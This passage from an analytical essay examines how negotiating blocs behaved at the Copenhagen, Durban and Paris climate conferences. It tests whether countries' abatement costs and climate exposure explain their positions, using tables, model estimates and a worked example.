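| Small islands (AOSIS) | A binding outcome, with the Kyoto Protocol kept | Warming below 1.5°C, with cuts by all major emitters | Predictable money for adaptation, technology and emission cuts | – |
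| Least developed countries | Kyoto Protocol kept, with the two tracks separate | New Kyoto targets for industrialised countries | More for their own fund, on top of ordinary aid | – |
| African Group | Kyoto Protocol kept | New Kyoto targets for industrialised countries | $10 billion a year for 2010–2012, with 40 per cent for Africa; $100 billion a year by 2020 | – |
| BASIC | Second Kyoto period, with no binding limits on developing countries | Industrialised countries more than 40 per cent below 1990 | A new fund under the convention | No international monitoring of actions that developing countries choose |
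| European Union | One binding agreement for all countries, by 2010 at the latest | Warming below 2°C; developed countries 30 per cent below 1990 by 2020 | About €100 billion a year by 2020 | – |
| Umbrella Group | A political agreement first, then a single binding treaty | Warming limited to 2°C; global emissions halved by 2050 | $10 billion a year by 2012 | Robust checks on its members' own cuts |

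The blocs were already fairly close on the amount of money but much further apart on legal form, because it would determine who had to accept a binding limit. The main dispute over verification was whether outsiders should check what developing countries did, as several developed countries wanted.

According to ASIL's *State of Play* (2009), President Obama and the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, had announced before the conference that it would not produce a legally binding agreement. The Umbrella Group could accept that, but Grenada, speaking for the small islands, called a purely political outcome inadequate.

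### Tuvalu's protocol

Australia, Costa Rica, Japan, Tuvalu and the United States had submitted drafts of a new protocol in June, in time to meet the six-month rule. Tuvalu's draft aimed to keep warming well below 1.5°C and greenhouse gas concentrations at or below 350 parts per million. Tuvalu described it as an addition to the Kyoto Protocol and wanted governments to adopt both the new protocol and an amended Kyoto Protocol as binding agreements in Copenhagen.

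On 9 December, Tuvalu asked the conference to set up a contact group, a formal committee whose meetings are usually open to observers. The conference's president, Connie Hedegaard of Denmark, proposed one. The small islands, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Senegal and Kenya supported it. Nine countries opposed it, according to the daily report by Akanle, Appleton and colleagues (2009): Saudi Arabia, India, Venezuela, Algeria, Kuwait, Oman, Nigeria, Ecuador and China. Seven were oil exporters. The other two, India and China, were the developing countries from which rich countries most wanted commitments. South Africa also spoke against a new protocol that day.

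This split fits the cost-and-exposure explanation well. The islands expected to gain a lot from a new treaty and had almost no emissions to cut. Senegal and Kenya were in a similar position. The opponents could expect a new treaty to limit their own emissions or reduce their oil sales.

The opponents gave a different reason. Chee (2009) explains in *COP 15 meeting suspended to resolve differences on legal outcome* that a contact group would have had to consider all five drafts, some of which would have replaced the Kyoto Protocol. Australia and Japan had proposed texts that would in effect have merged the two tracks and created new commitments for developing countries. India called new protocols premature. China said it sympathised with the islands but doubted the intentions behind some of the other proposals. Barbados, which also wanted to keep the two tracks, did not think a contact group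 would endanger them.

The opponents had some grounds for concern, because on the same day Japan and Russia told the Kyoto working group that they wanted a comprehensive global framework, not just an extension of the protocol. But the argument also suited China and India, which had no Kyoto targets. Chee reports that developed countries stayed silent while developing countries argued about the contact group.

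Hedegaard could not set up the contact group without consensus. She offered informal consultations instead, but Tuvalu rejected them as too closed, so she suspended the session. The next day, Tuvalu asked for a contact group on amendments to the Kyoto Protocol, which could pass with a three-quarters majority. China would discuss only a limited number of them, and that meeting was suspended too.

Maghamfar (2009), who was there with a university delegation, thought the suspensions did little practical harm because the real negotiations continued behind closed doors (*A Rift Appears Within the G77 + China*). It was very unusual, however, for members of the G77 and China to argue with each other in front of everyone else. Tuvalu raised its proposal again on 12 December, but the parties never agreed on how to discuss it, and it went onto the next year's agenda.

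### The suspension of 14 December

Five days after that argument, the African Group and the least developed countries called for a halt to all negotiations except those on industrialised countries' Kyoto targets after 2012. The rest of the G77 and China joined them in this protest against ministers' informal discussions, which covered only the convention track. BASIC's ministers walked out of a session the same day.

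For once, the poorest countries and the large emerging economies both wanted a treaty that bound only rich countries. Many negotiators from developed countries were angry about the lost time. One complained that developing countries were blocking progress for procedural reasons.

However, a new round of Kyoto targets would have been worth much more to China than to a country highly exposed to climate change, such as Bangladesh. The EU pointed out that countries with Kyoto targets produced only about 30 per cent of global emissions. Even deep cuts by those countries would have left most emissions without limits. The African Group and the least developed countries were defending a treaty that could no longer protect them on its own, probably because they doubted they would get a better one.

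### The Danish text and the small group

Denmark had been preparing a compromise text and had reportedly shown it to selected governments in November. The Guardian published a leaked draft in the first week of the conference. Several groups began writing their own texts in response, and some of those leaked too.

On 16 December, as the heads of government were arriving, Rasmussen took over from Hedegaard as president of the conference. Hedegaard announced that Denmark would present two texts based substantially on the work of the two tracks. Brazil objected that the conference hadn't yet received the convention track's report. China said the presidency could not "put forward text from the sky". India, South Africa, Sudan, Ecuador and Bolivia also objected. The Maldives wanted to go ahead with the Danish texts.

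The argument took most of a day. A plenary scheduled for one in the afternoon opened at ten in the evening, when the Costa Rican diplomat chairing it explained that Rasmussen was "consulting on how to conduct consultations". The next morning Rasmussen gave way and agreed to use only the texts the parties had negotiated themselves.

This solved the procedural problem but left the leaders with almost nothing to work from. Earlier in the year, the convention track's text had grown to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of square brackets marking disputed wording. Delegates split the unresolved issues among drafting groups on 17 December, when more than 100 leaders were already in the city or on their way.

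That evening, the EU proposed a "friends of the chair" group, a small meeting of selected countries that tries to settle the hardest points for everyone. Earlier climate conferences had often ended this way. Supporters included Japan, Canada, Australia, Colombia, the Marshall Islands and Guyana. Sudan preferred to continue in the drafting groups, and Venezuela rejected any process that left countries out. A delegate speaking for the G77 and China said that such a group would have to be open-ended and let each bloc choose its representatives.

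The small islands and the least developed countries were less worried about a small meeting than the G77's position suggests. They could hope to have a representative there. Two members of AOSIS had backed the EU's proposal, and the spokespeople for both blocs wanted to pass the hardest issues to ministers or leaders. When the drafting groups reported back at three in the morning on 18 December, most had made little progress.

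### The leaders' bargain

About 25 leaders and senior ministers wrote the Copenhagen Accord on 18 December. The group included the United States, the BASIC countries, Russia and several EU members, but also Grenada, the Maldives, Lesotho, Ethiopia and Algeria. Obama announced the deal to the press and left for Washington. Many delegates first learned of it on the internet.

The Accord was a political agreement with no binding targets. Its main terms were:

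- **Temperature:** countries would aim to keep warming below 2°C. A review due by 2015 would consider the islands' limit of 1.5°C.
- **Industrialised countries:** each would submit a target for 2020 by 31 January 2010. According to Bodansky (2010), in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*, they could choose their own level, base year and accounting rules.
- **Developing countries:** they would submit actions of their own choice by the same date. The least developed countries and small islands could act voluntarily and with support.
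- **Money:** developed countries promised close to $30 billion for 2010 to 2012, and a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. The larger sum depended on "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation".

The Accord had no global emissions target for 2050 and no date by which emissions should peak.

The most difficult point was how to check developing countries' actions, and the answer depended on who paid for them. Actions that received foreign support would be subject to international verification under rules set by the COP. Countries would check the actions they paid for themselves and report the results every two years. Other countries could then examine these reports through "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. The Bulletin describes this wording as reportedly a compromise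 between the United States and China.

Nobody had written those guidelines, so lawyers could read the compromise in very different ways. *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance* concludes that China and India had accepted more reporting but virtually no international verification. Bodansky thought the division between developed and developing countries was beginning to break down, because large developing countries had for the first time agreed to list their pledges internationally and let others examine the results. Both readings are reasonable, since a country such as China had accepted questions about its figures, but outsiders would not be able to inspect its power stations.

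The bargain suited the countries that negotiated it, given the costs each faced. China and India avoided binding limits, and the United States avoided a treaty that bound it but not them. The poorest countries and the small islands accepted no obligation to cut emissions and, along with Africa, got priority for adaptation money. But they got much less protection from warming than they had asked for.

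### The final plenary

Rasmussen presented the Accord to the full conference at three in the morning on 19 December and gave the parties an hour to read it and decide. The record shows that the groups representing poor and vulnerable countries supported it, although a common account says that these countries rejected a deal the major powers had made without them. Grenada, speaking for the small islands, said that its prime minister had taken part in the negotiations and that it stood by "the document and process". Lesotho supported the Accord for the least developed countries and Algeria for the African Group. The EU and the Umbrella Group's members also wanted the conference to adopt it.

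Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan opposed the Accord. An American delegate later put the number of opponents at "five or six". Costa Rica argued that, without consensus, the conference could at most issue the Accord as an information document. Sudan chaired the G77 and China at the time, which may have made its objections sound more representative than they were. Its delegate called the promised money a bribe and compared the 2°C limit to the Holocaust, and governments from several groups demanded that he withdraw the comparison.

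Tuvalu's objection is the easiest to explain by exposure to climate damage. Tuvalu complained that the Accord lacked a scientific basis, an international insurance mechanism and a guarantee that the Kyoto Protocol would continue. But the Maldives, another atoll state, asked the other developing countries to preserve the Accord. It too wanted to limit warming to 1.5°C, but thought the text could lead to a binding agreement in 2010.

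The two variables put Tuvalu and the Maldives in the same role, so they cannot explain this difference. The two countries may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen if the Accord failed. If the alternative was no agreement, a highly exposed country gained from even a weak one, as the pusher does in the worked example. If the alternative was a stronger treaty later, or a second Kyoto period, accepting the Accord could make things worse. The Maldives' delegates seem to have been more afraid of getting no agreement, and Tuvalu's of accepting one that made things worse.

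Costs and exposure explain the other opponents even less well. Venezuela was a major oil exporter, but Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua had little in common with it economically. All four belonged to ALBA, a left-wing Latin American alliance that opposed American influence in the region. Bolivia wanted warming limited to 1°C, which was stricter than the limit the small islands wanted. A few days earlier, Venezuela had sided with Saudi Arabia on Tuvalu's protocol. In the final plenary, the Saudi delegate said his country had helped negotiate the Accord, and he asked the parties to find a procedural way out.

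The supporters tried several ways to get around the objections. Britain suggested adopting the Accord and recording the names of the countries that disagreed, but Rasmussen answered that the consensus rule did not allow it. After an adjournment and informal talks involving the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, the Bahamian vice-president read out a short decision at 10.35 a.m. in which the COP only "takes note" of the Accord, and nobody blocked it.

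Governments that supported the Accord could then add their names to it. By 10 February 2010, more than 90 countries, which together produced over 80 per cent of global emissions, had declared their support to the secretariat, submitted their planned actions, or both. China, India, Brazil and South Africa had helped write the Accord, but they submitted their planned actions without expressly associating themselves with it.

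### Why the conference failed

The conference produced no binding treaty, and then failed to adopt the political agreement that leaders had made instead. Most explanations account for only one of these failures.

The dispute between the United States and China over legal form best explains why Copenhagen produced no treaty. *The International Climate Change Regime*, Bodansky's October 2010 policy brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, describes the dispute. The United States would accept legal commitments only if large developing countries accepted them too, though theirs could be much weaker. China refused any legal commitment to limit its emissions, however weak. The countries with Kyoto targets did not want a second round unless the United States and China both joined in. Each position made sense given the others, but no wording could satisfy all three. Copenhagen was also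 the first climate conference whose success depended on developing countries' emissions as well as rich countries'.

Bodansky thinks observers overstate the role of Denmark's mistakes and of obstruction by a few governments. He is probably right about the lack of a treaty. Obama and Rasmussen had given up on a binding agreement before the conference opened, so nothing that happened there can have prevented one.

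Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who advised the Maldives and sat in on the leaders' talks, blamed China. Soon after the summit, he wrote in The Guardian that Chinese officials had insisted on removing the 2050 targets, including one that applied only to rich countries. Papua New Guinea complained in the final plenary that some developing countries had sent officials instead of leaders, and that these officials had removed a lot of substance from the text. The Accord does lack a 2050 target. But Lynas was working for a country that badly wanted a stronger deal, and he saw only part of the negotiations.

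China had a good reason to object to the rich countries' target, because combined with a global target it implied a limit on developing countries' emissions. The G8 countries had endorsed halving global emissions by 2050 and cutting those of developed countries by 80 per cent. Suppose that rich and developing countries each emit 50 units. Halving the total leaves 50, and the rich countries would use 10 of them. Developing countries would be left with 40, a fifth less than before, although their economies were expected to grow several times over. Even on its own, the rich countries' target made it easier to ask what everyone else would do. On this reading, Lynas's account supports Bodansky's, because the officials were resisting an implied limit on China's emissions.

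The United States also lacked a climate law. The House of Representatives had passed a bill but the Senate had not, so Obama could not offer much more than the bill contained. The American pledge of 17 per cent below 2005 was explicitly subject to legislation, and Canada tied its own target to the American one. The American offer was therefore weak and uncertain, which gave China a good argument for waiting. A law would have helped, but Bodansky doubts that it would have changed China's refusal to accept legally binding commitments.

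Bad chairing and the exclusion of small states explain the second failure better. Denmark's secretive drafting created distrust and took up most of a day when the conference had only three left. Leaders then announced a deal before most delegations had seen it, and the president gave those delegations an hour to read it. Venezuela complained that only 25 of 192 countries had taken part. This was a fair objection to the procedure, although representatives of the main blocs of vulnerable countries were in the room and defended the result. Venezuela and Sudan had also opposed forming a small group the night before, when the blocs might still have chosen its members.

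A more skilful president might have got the Accord adopted. At Cancún a year later, Patricia Espinosa overruled Bolivia's lone objection, and the conference adopted most of the Accord's terms as formal decisions. Bodansky had written a few weeks before Cancún that there was no reason to expect a better outcome there. He was right about binding targets, which Cancún did not produce either, but he underestimated how much a trusted chair could do with an existing bargain. Rasmussen had a harder task than Espinosa, because he faced several objectors and had already lost the confidence of many delegations.

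### What the pledges would have cost

If abatement costs explain the deadlock, the countries that resisted most should have faced the highest costs. *Comparing Climate Commitments* (McKibbin, Morris and Wilcoxen, 2010) uses an 11-region model of the world economy to estimate the economic effects of the pledges that countries submitted after the summit. In the model, each country with an economy-wide pledge meets the weakest target it offered by putting a price on carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The price starts in 2012 and rises by 4 per cent a year above inflation. Countries cannot trade allowances or use forest credits.

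The table gives results for 2020 relative to a projection without these policies. Carbon prices are in 2006 US dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Region | Emissions (%) | Carbon price ($) | GDP (%) | Consumption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −33 | 38 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Japan | −48 | 69 | −5.1 | −3.1 |
| Western Europe | −36 | 78 | −4.9 | −3.1 |
| Australia | −35 | 22 | −6.3 | −2.0 |
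| Canada and New Zealand | −25 | 25 | −5.6 | −3.9 |
| Former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | −1 | 1 | −2.9 | −3.4 |
| China | −22 | 21 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| India | 0 | 1 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| Brazil | +1 | None | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| OPEC | +1 | None | −5.9 | −13.2 |
| Other developing countries | +1 | None | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The carbon price again gives the marginal abatement cost. The GDP and consumption figures measure the combined effect of all countries' pledges. OPEC has no carbon price, but its consumption falls the most because the rest of the world buys less oil. Australia's GDP falls further than Japan's, even though Australia's carbon price is less than a third of Japan's, partly because capital moves to the United States in the model.

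Some of the resistance in Copenhagen matches these figures. Six of the nine countries that opposed the contact group on Tuvalu's protocol belonged to OPEC. China's consumption falls by more than any other region's except OPEC's, which is a good reason for it to be wary of going further. The small islands and most of the least developed countries had no binding pledges to pay for.

Western Europe faced the highest carbon price, yet the EU wanted a binding treaty and offered to raise its emissions cut from 20 to 30 per cent if others made comparable efforts. Japan made by far the deepest cut from its projected emissions. The United States had a much lower carbon price than either and hardly any loss of consumption, but it could not promise more because of the difficulty of getting a bill through the Senate. National averages reveal little about this obstacle, because a small loss for the whole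 country can be a large one for a coal-mining state with two senators.

India is the clearest exception. Its pledge costs nothing in the model, because its emissions per unit of GDP fall by about 20 per cent by 2020 without any new policy. But India had resisted a binding cap on its later growth, and an estimate of its 2020 pledge does not include the cost of such a cap.

The estimates are also a poor test because governments chose their own pledges. A country that resisted strongly could submit a cheap pledge, so a low cost may be the result of resistance rather than evidence against it. A better test would compare the estimated costs to countries of the proposals they rejected, which for China and India would include a binding cap.

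The headline targets were also a bad guide to effort. In the model, the American target amounts to 17 per cent below 2005 levels but only 1 per cent below 1990 levels, while Australia's is 18 per cent below 2005 levels and 30 per cent above 1990 levels. A negotiator could make almost any country's target, except Japan's, look ambitious or weak by choosing the base year.

These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. China's pledge is expensive in the model partly because China's emissions per unit of GDP are projected to fall by only 26 per cent without new policies, and China promised 40 per cent. A more optimistic projection would make the same pledge much cheaper. The model treats Brazil as having no economy-wide target, because Brazil had committed itself to particular measures, and gives no separate figure for South Africa, so it cannot be used to compare the four members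 of BASIC.

An OECD working paper, *Costs, Revenues, and Effectiveness of the Copenhagen Accord Emission Pledges for 2020*, puts the cost of the pledges at only about 0.3 per cent of GDP, both for Annex I countries and for the others. McKibbin and colleagues estimate a 3.2 per cent fall in global GDP, but they exclude trading and forest credits, which may explain part of the gap. If the OECD figures are more accurate, the pledges were cheap for both sides, and the fight over legal form was mainly about what binding limits might cost after 2020.

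## Alliances across the cost lines: Durban 2011 and Paris 2015

At Copenhagen, the EU had concentrated on the United States and the large emerging economies, and many of its delegates felt that others had made the deal without them. The EU then turned back to older allies, the small islands and the least developed countries. These countries had almost no emissions to cut, while the EU's cuts were among the most expensive in the world.

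### What each side offered in Durban

Japan, Canada and Russia had refused to accept new Kyoto targets after 2012, which left the EU as the only large emitter willing to consider a second period. *The EU and the progressive alliance negotiating in Durban* (van Schaik, 2012), which draws on interviews with more than 15 officials from the EU and its allies, reports that EU members disagreed about what to ask for in return. Belgium and Sweden wanted to support a second period anyway, to rebuild trust with poor countries. The European Commission and the largest member states wanted to use it as a bargaining chip. They won, and the EU would accept new Kyoto targets only if everyone else agreed to a roadmap towards a binding treaty for all countries.

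The offer added almost nothing to the EU's abatement costs, because EU law already required the 20 per cent cut by 2020 that it would put into the Kyoto Protocol. But the islands, the least developed countries and the African Group had all fought in Copenhagen for a second Kyoto period, and China and India wanted one too. The EU also offered climate finance, and it had a fairly good record of paying what it had promised for 2010 to 2012.

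In return, the poorer countries gave the EU numbers and legitimacy. Their support made it hard for BASIC to claim to speak for the developing world or to dismiss the roadmap as a rich countries' scheme. But they produced only a small share of global emissions. Van Schaik estimates that the Cartagena Dialogue, a wider circle of sympathetic governments that included Australia, Chile and the small islands, produced about 16 per cent of global emissions in 2005, and more than three-quarters of that came from the EU.

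On 9 December 2011, the last scheduled day of the conference, the three groups published a joint statement calling for a second Kyoto period and a "robust mandate and roadmap for a legally binding instrument" (text in Mother Jones, *A Roadmap Out of Durban?*, 2011). All parties would have to make commitments under the new instrument, but in line with their "common but differentiated responsibility", the convention's principle that richer countries should do more. This wording protected the least developed countries from the heavy obligations they had reason to fear. The EU claimed that more than 120 of the 194 parties backed its roadmap, according to SAnews' *EU teams up with smaller states at COP17*.

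### How the holdouts moved

The United States, Brazil, China and India wanted any new negotiations to start in 2015 at the earliest and any resulting agreement to take effect only after 2020, according to BBC News' *Alliance pushes for climate deal*. The American envoy, Todd Stern, then surprised observers by backing the idea of a roadmap. The State Department quickly explained that he supported a process to negotiate a new accord but had not said that the process should end in a legally binding agreement. Grenada's foreign minister, Karl Hood, said he would like to see the American support in the negotiating room.

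In van Schaik's account, the EU first won over Brazil and other Latin American countries, which helped bring in the United States. China moved next because it did not want to look like the spoiler, which left India to argue almost alone.

Pressure was only part of the reason. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 November* (2011), the EU also had to assure China and India that they would only be expected to turn their existing pledges into a new legal form. The new agreement would apply only "from 2020", so neither country had to do more before then. The small islands criticised this concession by their ally because it delayed stricter cuts by the largest emitters for most of a decade.

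The last dispute was about legal form. By the early hours of Sunday 11 December, about 36 hours after the conference was due to end, the draft called for a protocol, another legal instrument or a "legal outcome". The EU thought the third option might let countries avoid a binding treaty. India's minister objected to shifting burdens onto developing countries and said India would "never be intimidated by threats". The conference's president asked the two sides to settle the dispute in a huddle on the plenary floor, where they agreed on "an agreed outcome with legal force". Van Schaik reports that an American legal adviser allegedly suggested that wording.

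The phrase was vague enough that the EU could say the result would have legal force and apply to all parties, while India could still argue for something weaker than a protocol. The Bulletin warned that other countries might later use the phrase as an "escape hatch".

BASIC spoke in plenary as a single group for the first time in Durban, but its members wanted different things. South Africa, which was presiding, wanted a successful conference that preserved the Kyoto Protocol. Brazil called for a legally binding agreement. China let India make most of the argument about equity, and India held out the longest. Costs explain the positions of Brazil and India fairly well, since Brazil could make cheap reductions and India had the most growth to lose from a cap. They don't explain South Africa's position, because its coal-based economy gave it good reason to side with India.

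Raman, in *Major clash of paradigms in launch of new climate talks*, complains that delegates received the Durban package on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, after many ministers had gone home. The alliance came under strain almost immediately. The islands and the least developed countries wanted the second Kyoto period to end in 2017, so that the EU would have to set a stricter target sooner. The EU wanted 2020, partly because Poland strongly opposed going beyond a 20 per cent emissions cut. A year later in Doha, governments chose 2020.

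### Two opposite responses from developing countries

The Durban decision threatened the old exemption because it called for an agreement that would apply to all parties. In October 2012, a group of governments met in Beijing to defend it and became known as the Like-Minded Developing Countries. They included China, India, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Bolivia and Malaysia. They argued that the new agreement had to follow the convention, including its division into Annex I and non-Annex I parties, and that rich countries should meet their existing obligations before asking others for more.

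These countries had very different economies. Saudi Arabia feared for its oil income and India for its growth, while Bolivia's government objected to the rich countries' approach on political grounds as much as economic ones. But the convention's dividing line favoured all of them, and they would all lose something if it disappeared.

Six Latin American countries did the opposite. At the Doha conference that December, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama and Peru formed the Independent Association of Latin America and the Caribbean (AILAC, from its Spanish initials). They said every country should act, including themselves, and used their own willingness to act as leverage with rich countries and large emerging ones. They too were exempt under the Kyoto Protocol. They had less to lose than China because their emissions were fairly small and several relied heavily on hydropower.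 But Colombia was a large coal exporter, so cost alone hardly explains why it joined.

### Letting each country set its own cost

In Warsaw in 2013, governments invited every party to prepare a "nationally determined contribution", a climate plan whose content each country would choose. Countries that listed pledges under the Copenhagen Accord had already chosen their own, and the invitation extended this approach to every party.

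The four invented countries from the worked example show what this change does. Each has a quarter of total emissions, so when one country cuts by one percentage point, total emissions fall by only a quarter of a point. That country gains b/4 but still pays the full cost. A country that considers only its own interests therefore cuts until b/4 equals cq, which gives q = b/(4c).

| Role | Cut it chooses (%) | Net gain when all choose their own cuts | Net gain from a common cut of 5% |
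|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 10 | 21.3 | 37.5 |
| Intermediate | 2.5 | 28.8 | 30 |
| Bystander | 2.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Dragger | 0.6 | 7.7 | 0 |

The average cut is 3.9 per cent. Together the four countries gain about 65, compared with 75 from a common cut of 5 per cent and 100 from a common cut of 10 per cent. The dragger now does well and has no reason to use its veto, but the pusher loses much of what it could have gained.

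A bigger problem is that self-interested countries would make exactly these cuts without any treaty. The agreement adds something only if money, reviews or public pressure lead countries to pledge more. So once countries could choose their own targets, it made sense for the ambitious ones to fight for regular reviews and for the reluctant ones to resist them.

The real plans had much the same strengths and weaknesses. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015), countries responsible for 95 per cent of global emissions had submitted 189 plans by the end of the Paris conference, but together these put the world on a path to about 3°C of warming. The Kyoto Protocol had set binding targets for far fewer countries.

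Letting countries choose their own plans also made it easier for rich and poor countries to work together. The Marshall Islands and the United States could never have agreed on an American target. Since each country now set its own, the two could instead agree on a temperature goal and a schedule of reviews.

### Assembling the High Ambition Coalition

Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, a country of low-lying Pacific atolls, spent much of 2015 building such an alliance. So did the EU's climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, and the two sides later gave different accounts of who had started it. Arias Cañete, in *EU Climate Commissioner*, called it a "masterplan of Europe and its allies" and dated it to a meeting in Berlin that he had co-chaired. Ed King, who covered the summit for Climate Home, found others who credited de Brum. The Bulletin also says that the Marshall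 Islands brought the ministers together, and Arias Cañete himself called de Brum the group's "proud leader". The EU probably supplied much of the organisation, but an atoll state was a more persuasive leader because nobody could suspect it of wanting to hold back a commercial rival.

| Date in 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 May | Ministers and officials from 13 countries, including Norway, Angola, Mexico, Grenada and the Gambia, meet the EU in Berlin |
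| July | De Brum sounds out more governments at a ministerial meeting in Paris |
| November | Ministers at the group's meetings represent more than 80 countries, by Arias Cañete's count, and the United States makes contact |
| 6 December | The United States joins the group for dinner at a Paris restaurant |
| 8 December | The EU and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries announce shared demands |
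| 9 December | The United States formally joins |
| By 11 December | Brazil joins; Canada, Australia and Japan are among the other late members |

Several of the early participants sold oil, including Norway, Angola and Mexico, so low costs did not unite the group. Brazil's entry attracted the most attention because Brazil broke with its BASIC partners while China and India were still resisting five-yearly reviews and stricter reporting. King quotes Dean Bialek, a negotiator for the Marshall Islands, calling Brazil's climate plan "head and shoulders above" those of the other BASIC countries. Brazil had offered an absolute limit on its emissions, so a progress review was less of a threat to Brazil than to India.

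De Brum listed four demands, according to *What’s behind movement for ‘high ambition’ in Paris?*: recognition of the 1.5°C goal, a clear path to a low-carbon future, updated targets every five years, and support for developing countries, including the promised $100 billion a year. All four reached the Paris Agreement or the decision that accompanied it, in some form:

- **Temperature:** the parties aim to keep warming "well below 2°C" and to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5°C, the limit that the small islands had proposed before Copenhagen.
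- **Long-term path:** emissions should peak as soon as possible, and in the second half of the century they should not exceed what forests and other sinks remove.
- **Reviews:** each country submits a new plan every five years, and from 2023 the parties also take stock of their collective progress every five years.
- **Money:** developed countries extended the $100 billion goal to 2025.

The islands also won a separate article on loss and damage, meaning harm from warming that adaptation cannot prevent. But the accompanying decision says the article provides no basis for liability or compensation, which protected the large emitters from the cost they might have feared most.

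### Bloc or publicity campaign?

South Africa's chief negotiator, Alf Wills, told the newspaper City Press (2015) that he had heard about the coalition only through the press. He said the coalition was not discussing with anyone how to settle the difficult points. China's Gao Feng made similar comments. South Africa was chairing the G77 and China bloc and did not want it to split, so Wills had a motive to play the coalition down.

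Still, he had a point about the membership. The coalition's claim to more than 100 members relied on counting all 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, including South Africa. Tuvalu's envoy, Ian Fry, had attended the dinner on 6 December, but he told King that the coalition was a "self proclaimed group" and that Tuvalu was not part of it.

*High ambition coalition! Are you joking?*, published in the Indian newspaper Millennium Post, raised a different objection. It described the coalition as rich countries that wanted to shift the burden to others, joined by 79 countries with "no serious obligations". It also pointed out that the poorer members wanted a legally binding agreement, while the United States did not want binding targets. The criticism about shifting the burden is partly right, because the demand for stricter reviews put pressure on China and India and required almost nothing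 of small islands. But the islands had good reason to want Chinese and Indian emissions to fall, regardless of who else wanted this.

The coalition seems to have been both a real alliance and a publicity campaign. A core of ministers had met for months and agreed on specific demands, but most of the other members joined in the last week and did little beyond lending their names. The publicity also put pressure on other countries. Arias Cañete said the debate came to be about "the willing versus the unwilling", and no country wanted to look unwilling.

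It is harder to tell how much the coalition changed the agreement. Saudi Arabia and China had resisted substantive conclusions from an official review of the 2°C goal in the first week, so the reference to 1.5°C was not assured. But the French presidency ran the talks well, and the United States and China had already agreed in 2014 on a softer formula for differences between countries, which the Paris Agreement used. The 1.5°C goal was also easy to accept because it did not oblige any particular country to cut more. Arias Cañete, a leading champion of the goal, insisted right after the summit that the EU would not consider changing its own climate targets before 2020.

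### Belém and Antalya

The High Ambition Coalition survived Paris as an informal group, and its website still describes members from several negotiating blocs. Marshall Islands Journal's *Climate ‘state of play’*, a generous account from the country that founded the coalition, credits the group with helping to secure later promises to double adaptation finance and move away from fossil fuels.

At COP30 in Belém in 2025, more than 80 countries, including the Marshall Islands, Colombia and several EU members, called for a roadmap away from fossil fuels, but the final decision did not include one. The same demand reportedly split the small islands at the Antalya conference a year later, when only some of them joined the EU in the coalition, and the conference collapsed.

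A fossil fuel roadmap is a much harder demand for such an alliance than five-yearly reviews were. A country can meet a self-chosen target in whatever way costs it least, but a roadmap singles out the products that oil and coal exporters sell, so it brings back the unequal costs that the Paris approach had largely avoided. The coalition in Paris also had the United States and Brazil on its side and needed to isolate only a few holdouts. By the time of the Antalya conference, the United States had left the Paris Agreement.

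## How well costs and exposure explain the blocs

The coalitions of Durban and Paris joined countries with very different abatement costs, and costs often varied just as much within a single bloc. The table compares what each bloc did with what its costs and exposure would predict. The proposed rule is the Kyoto Protocol's targets for the first three groups and a binding successor treaty for BASIC. The exposure ratings are rough judgements.

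| | Small islands (AOSIS) | Umbrella Group | Least developed countries | BASIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abatement cost | Unclear; possibly a large share of income | High in the United States, Canada and Australia; lower in Japan; almost nothing in Russia and Ukraine | Low today, high under a lasting cap | Low in Brazil, high in South Africa, mainly forgone growth in India |
| Climate exposure | Very high | Low to medium | High | Medium to high |
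| Cost under the proposed rule | Almost none | High for buyers if the rules limit trading; lost sales for Russia and Ukraine | None | Potentially high for all four |
| Role the two variables predict | Pusher or intermediate | Mostly dragger; Russia and Ukraine bystanders | Pusher or intermediate | A different role for almost every member |
| What the group did | Demanded the strictest targets, but split over forests | Negotiated targets, then fought for cheap ways to meet them | Backed strict targets for others, but put adaptation money first | Opposed binding targets and outside checks |
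| What else held it together | Shared expertise and a recognised voice | Being outside the EU | A UN list that brings aid and trade benefits | Status and mutual suspicion |

The cost of the proposed rule matches behaviour much better than abatement cost does, most clearly in the case of BASIC.

However, someone who already knows how a country behaved can usually find a rule that would have been expensive for it, so a fair test has to estimate the costs before looking at the behaviour. Costs and exposure also fail to explain some positions. The EU wanted a strict treaty although its cuts were among the most expensive, and Tuvalu and the Maldives disagreed about the Copenhagen Accord although both were highly exposed atoll states.

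### Tests of the two variables

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested their theory on two treaties. They used numerical data to rate each country high or low on both variables, then compared the predicted roles with how governments had behaved. The predictions were largely right for the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. But only the pushers behaved as predicted in the case of an agreement to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent to reduce acid rain. Most countries in the other three groups were passive.

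Rowlands applied the theory to climate policy in 1995, with poor results. Only 11 of the 24 countries he studied behaved as predicted. He scored their exposure by the expected effects of sea-level rise and damage to farming. He took abatement costs from three earlier studies and filled the gaps with projected energy needs and the scope for switching fuels. He expected pushers to promote an agreement, draggers to resist it and intermediates to stay passive. The theory should do better on climate change than on ozone, because its categories work best when countries differ a lot, and interests differ more on climate.

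With three possible responses, random guessing would get eight countries right on average, and would get 11 or more right about one time in seven. Rowlands still thought the theory might be useful, but his result only weakly supports it.

*Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (Schuster 2018), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Oregon, later tested the theory by comparing measures of exposure and abatement cost with countries' observed positions. The theory predicted a country's exact role about a third of the time and came close about two-thirds of the time. Guessing among the four roles would be exactly right a quarter of the time, so the improvement is small. Paris was also a difficult test for the theory because each country chose its own target, which left draggers with much less to resist.

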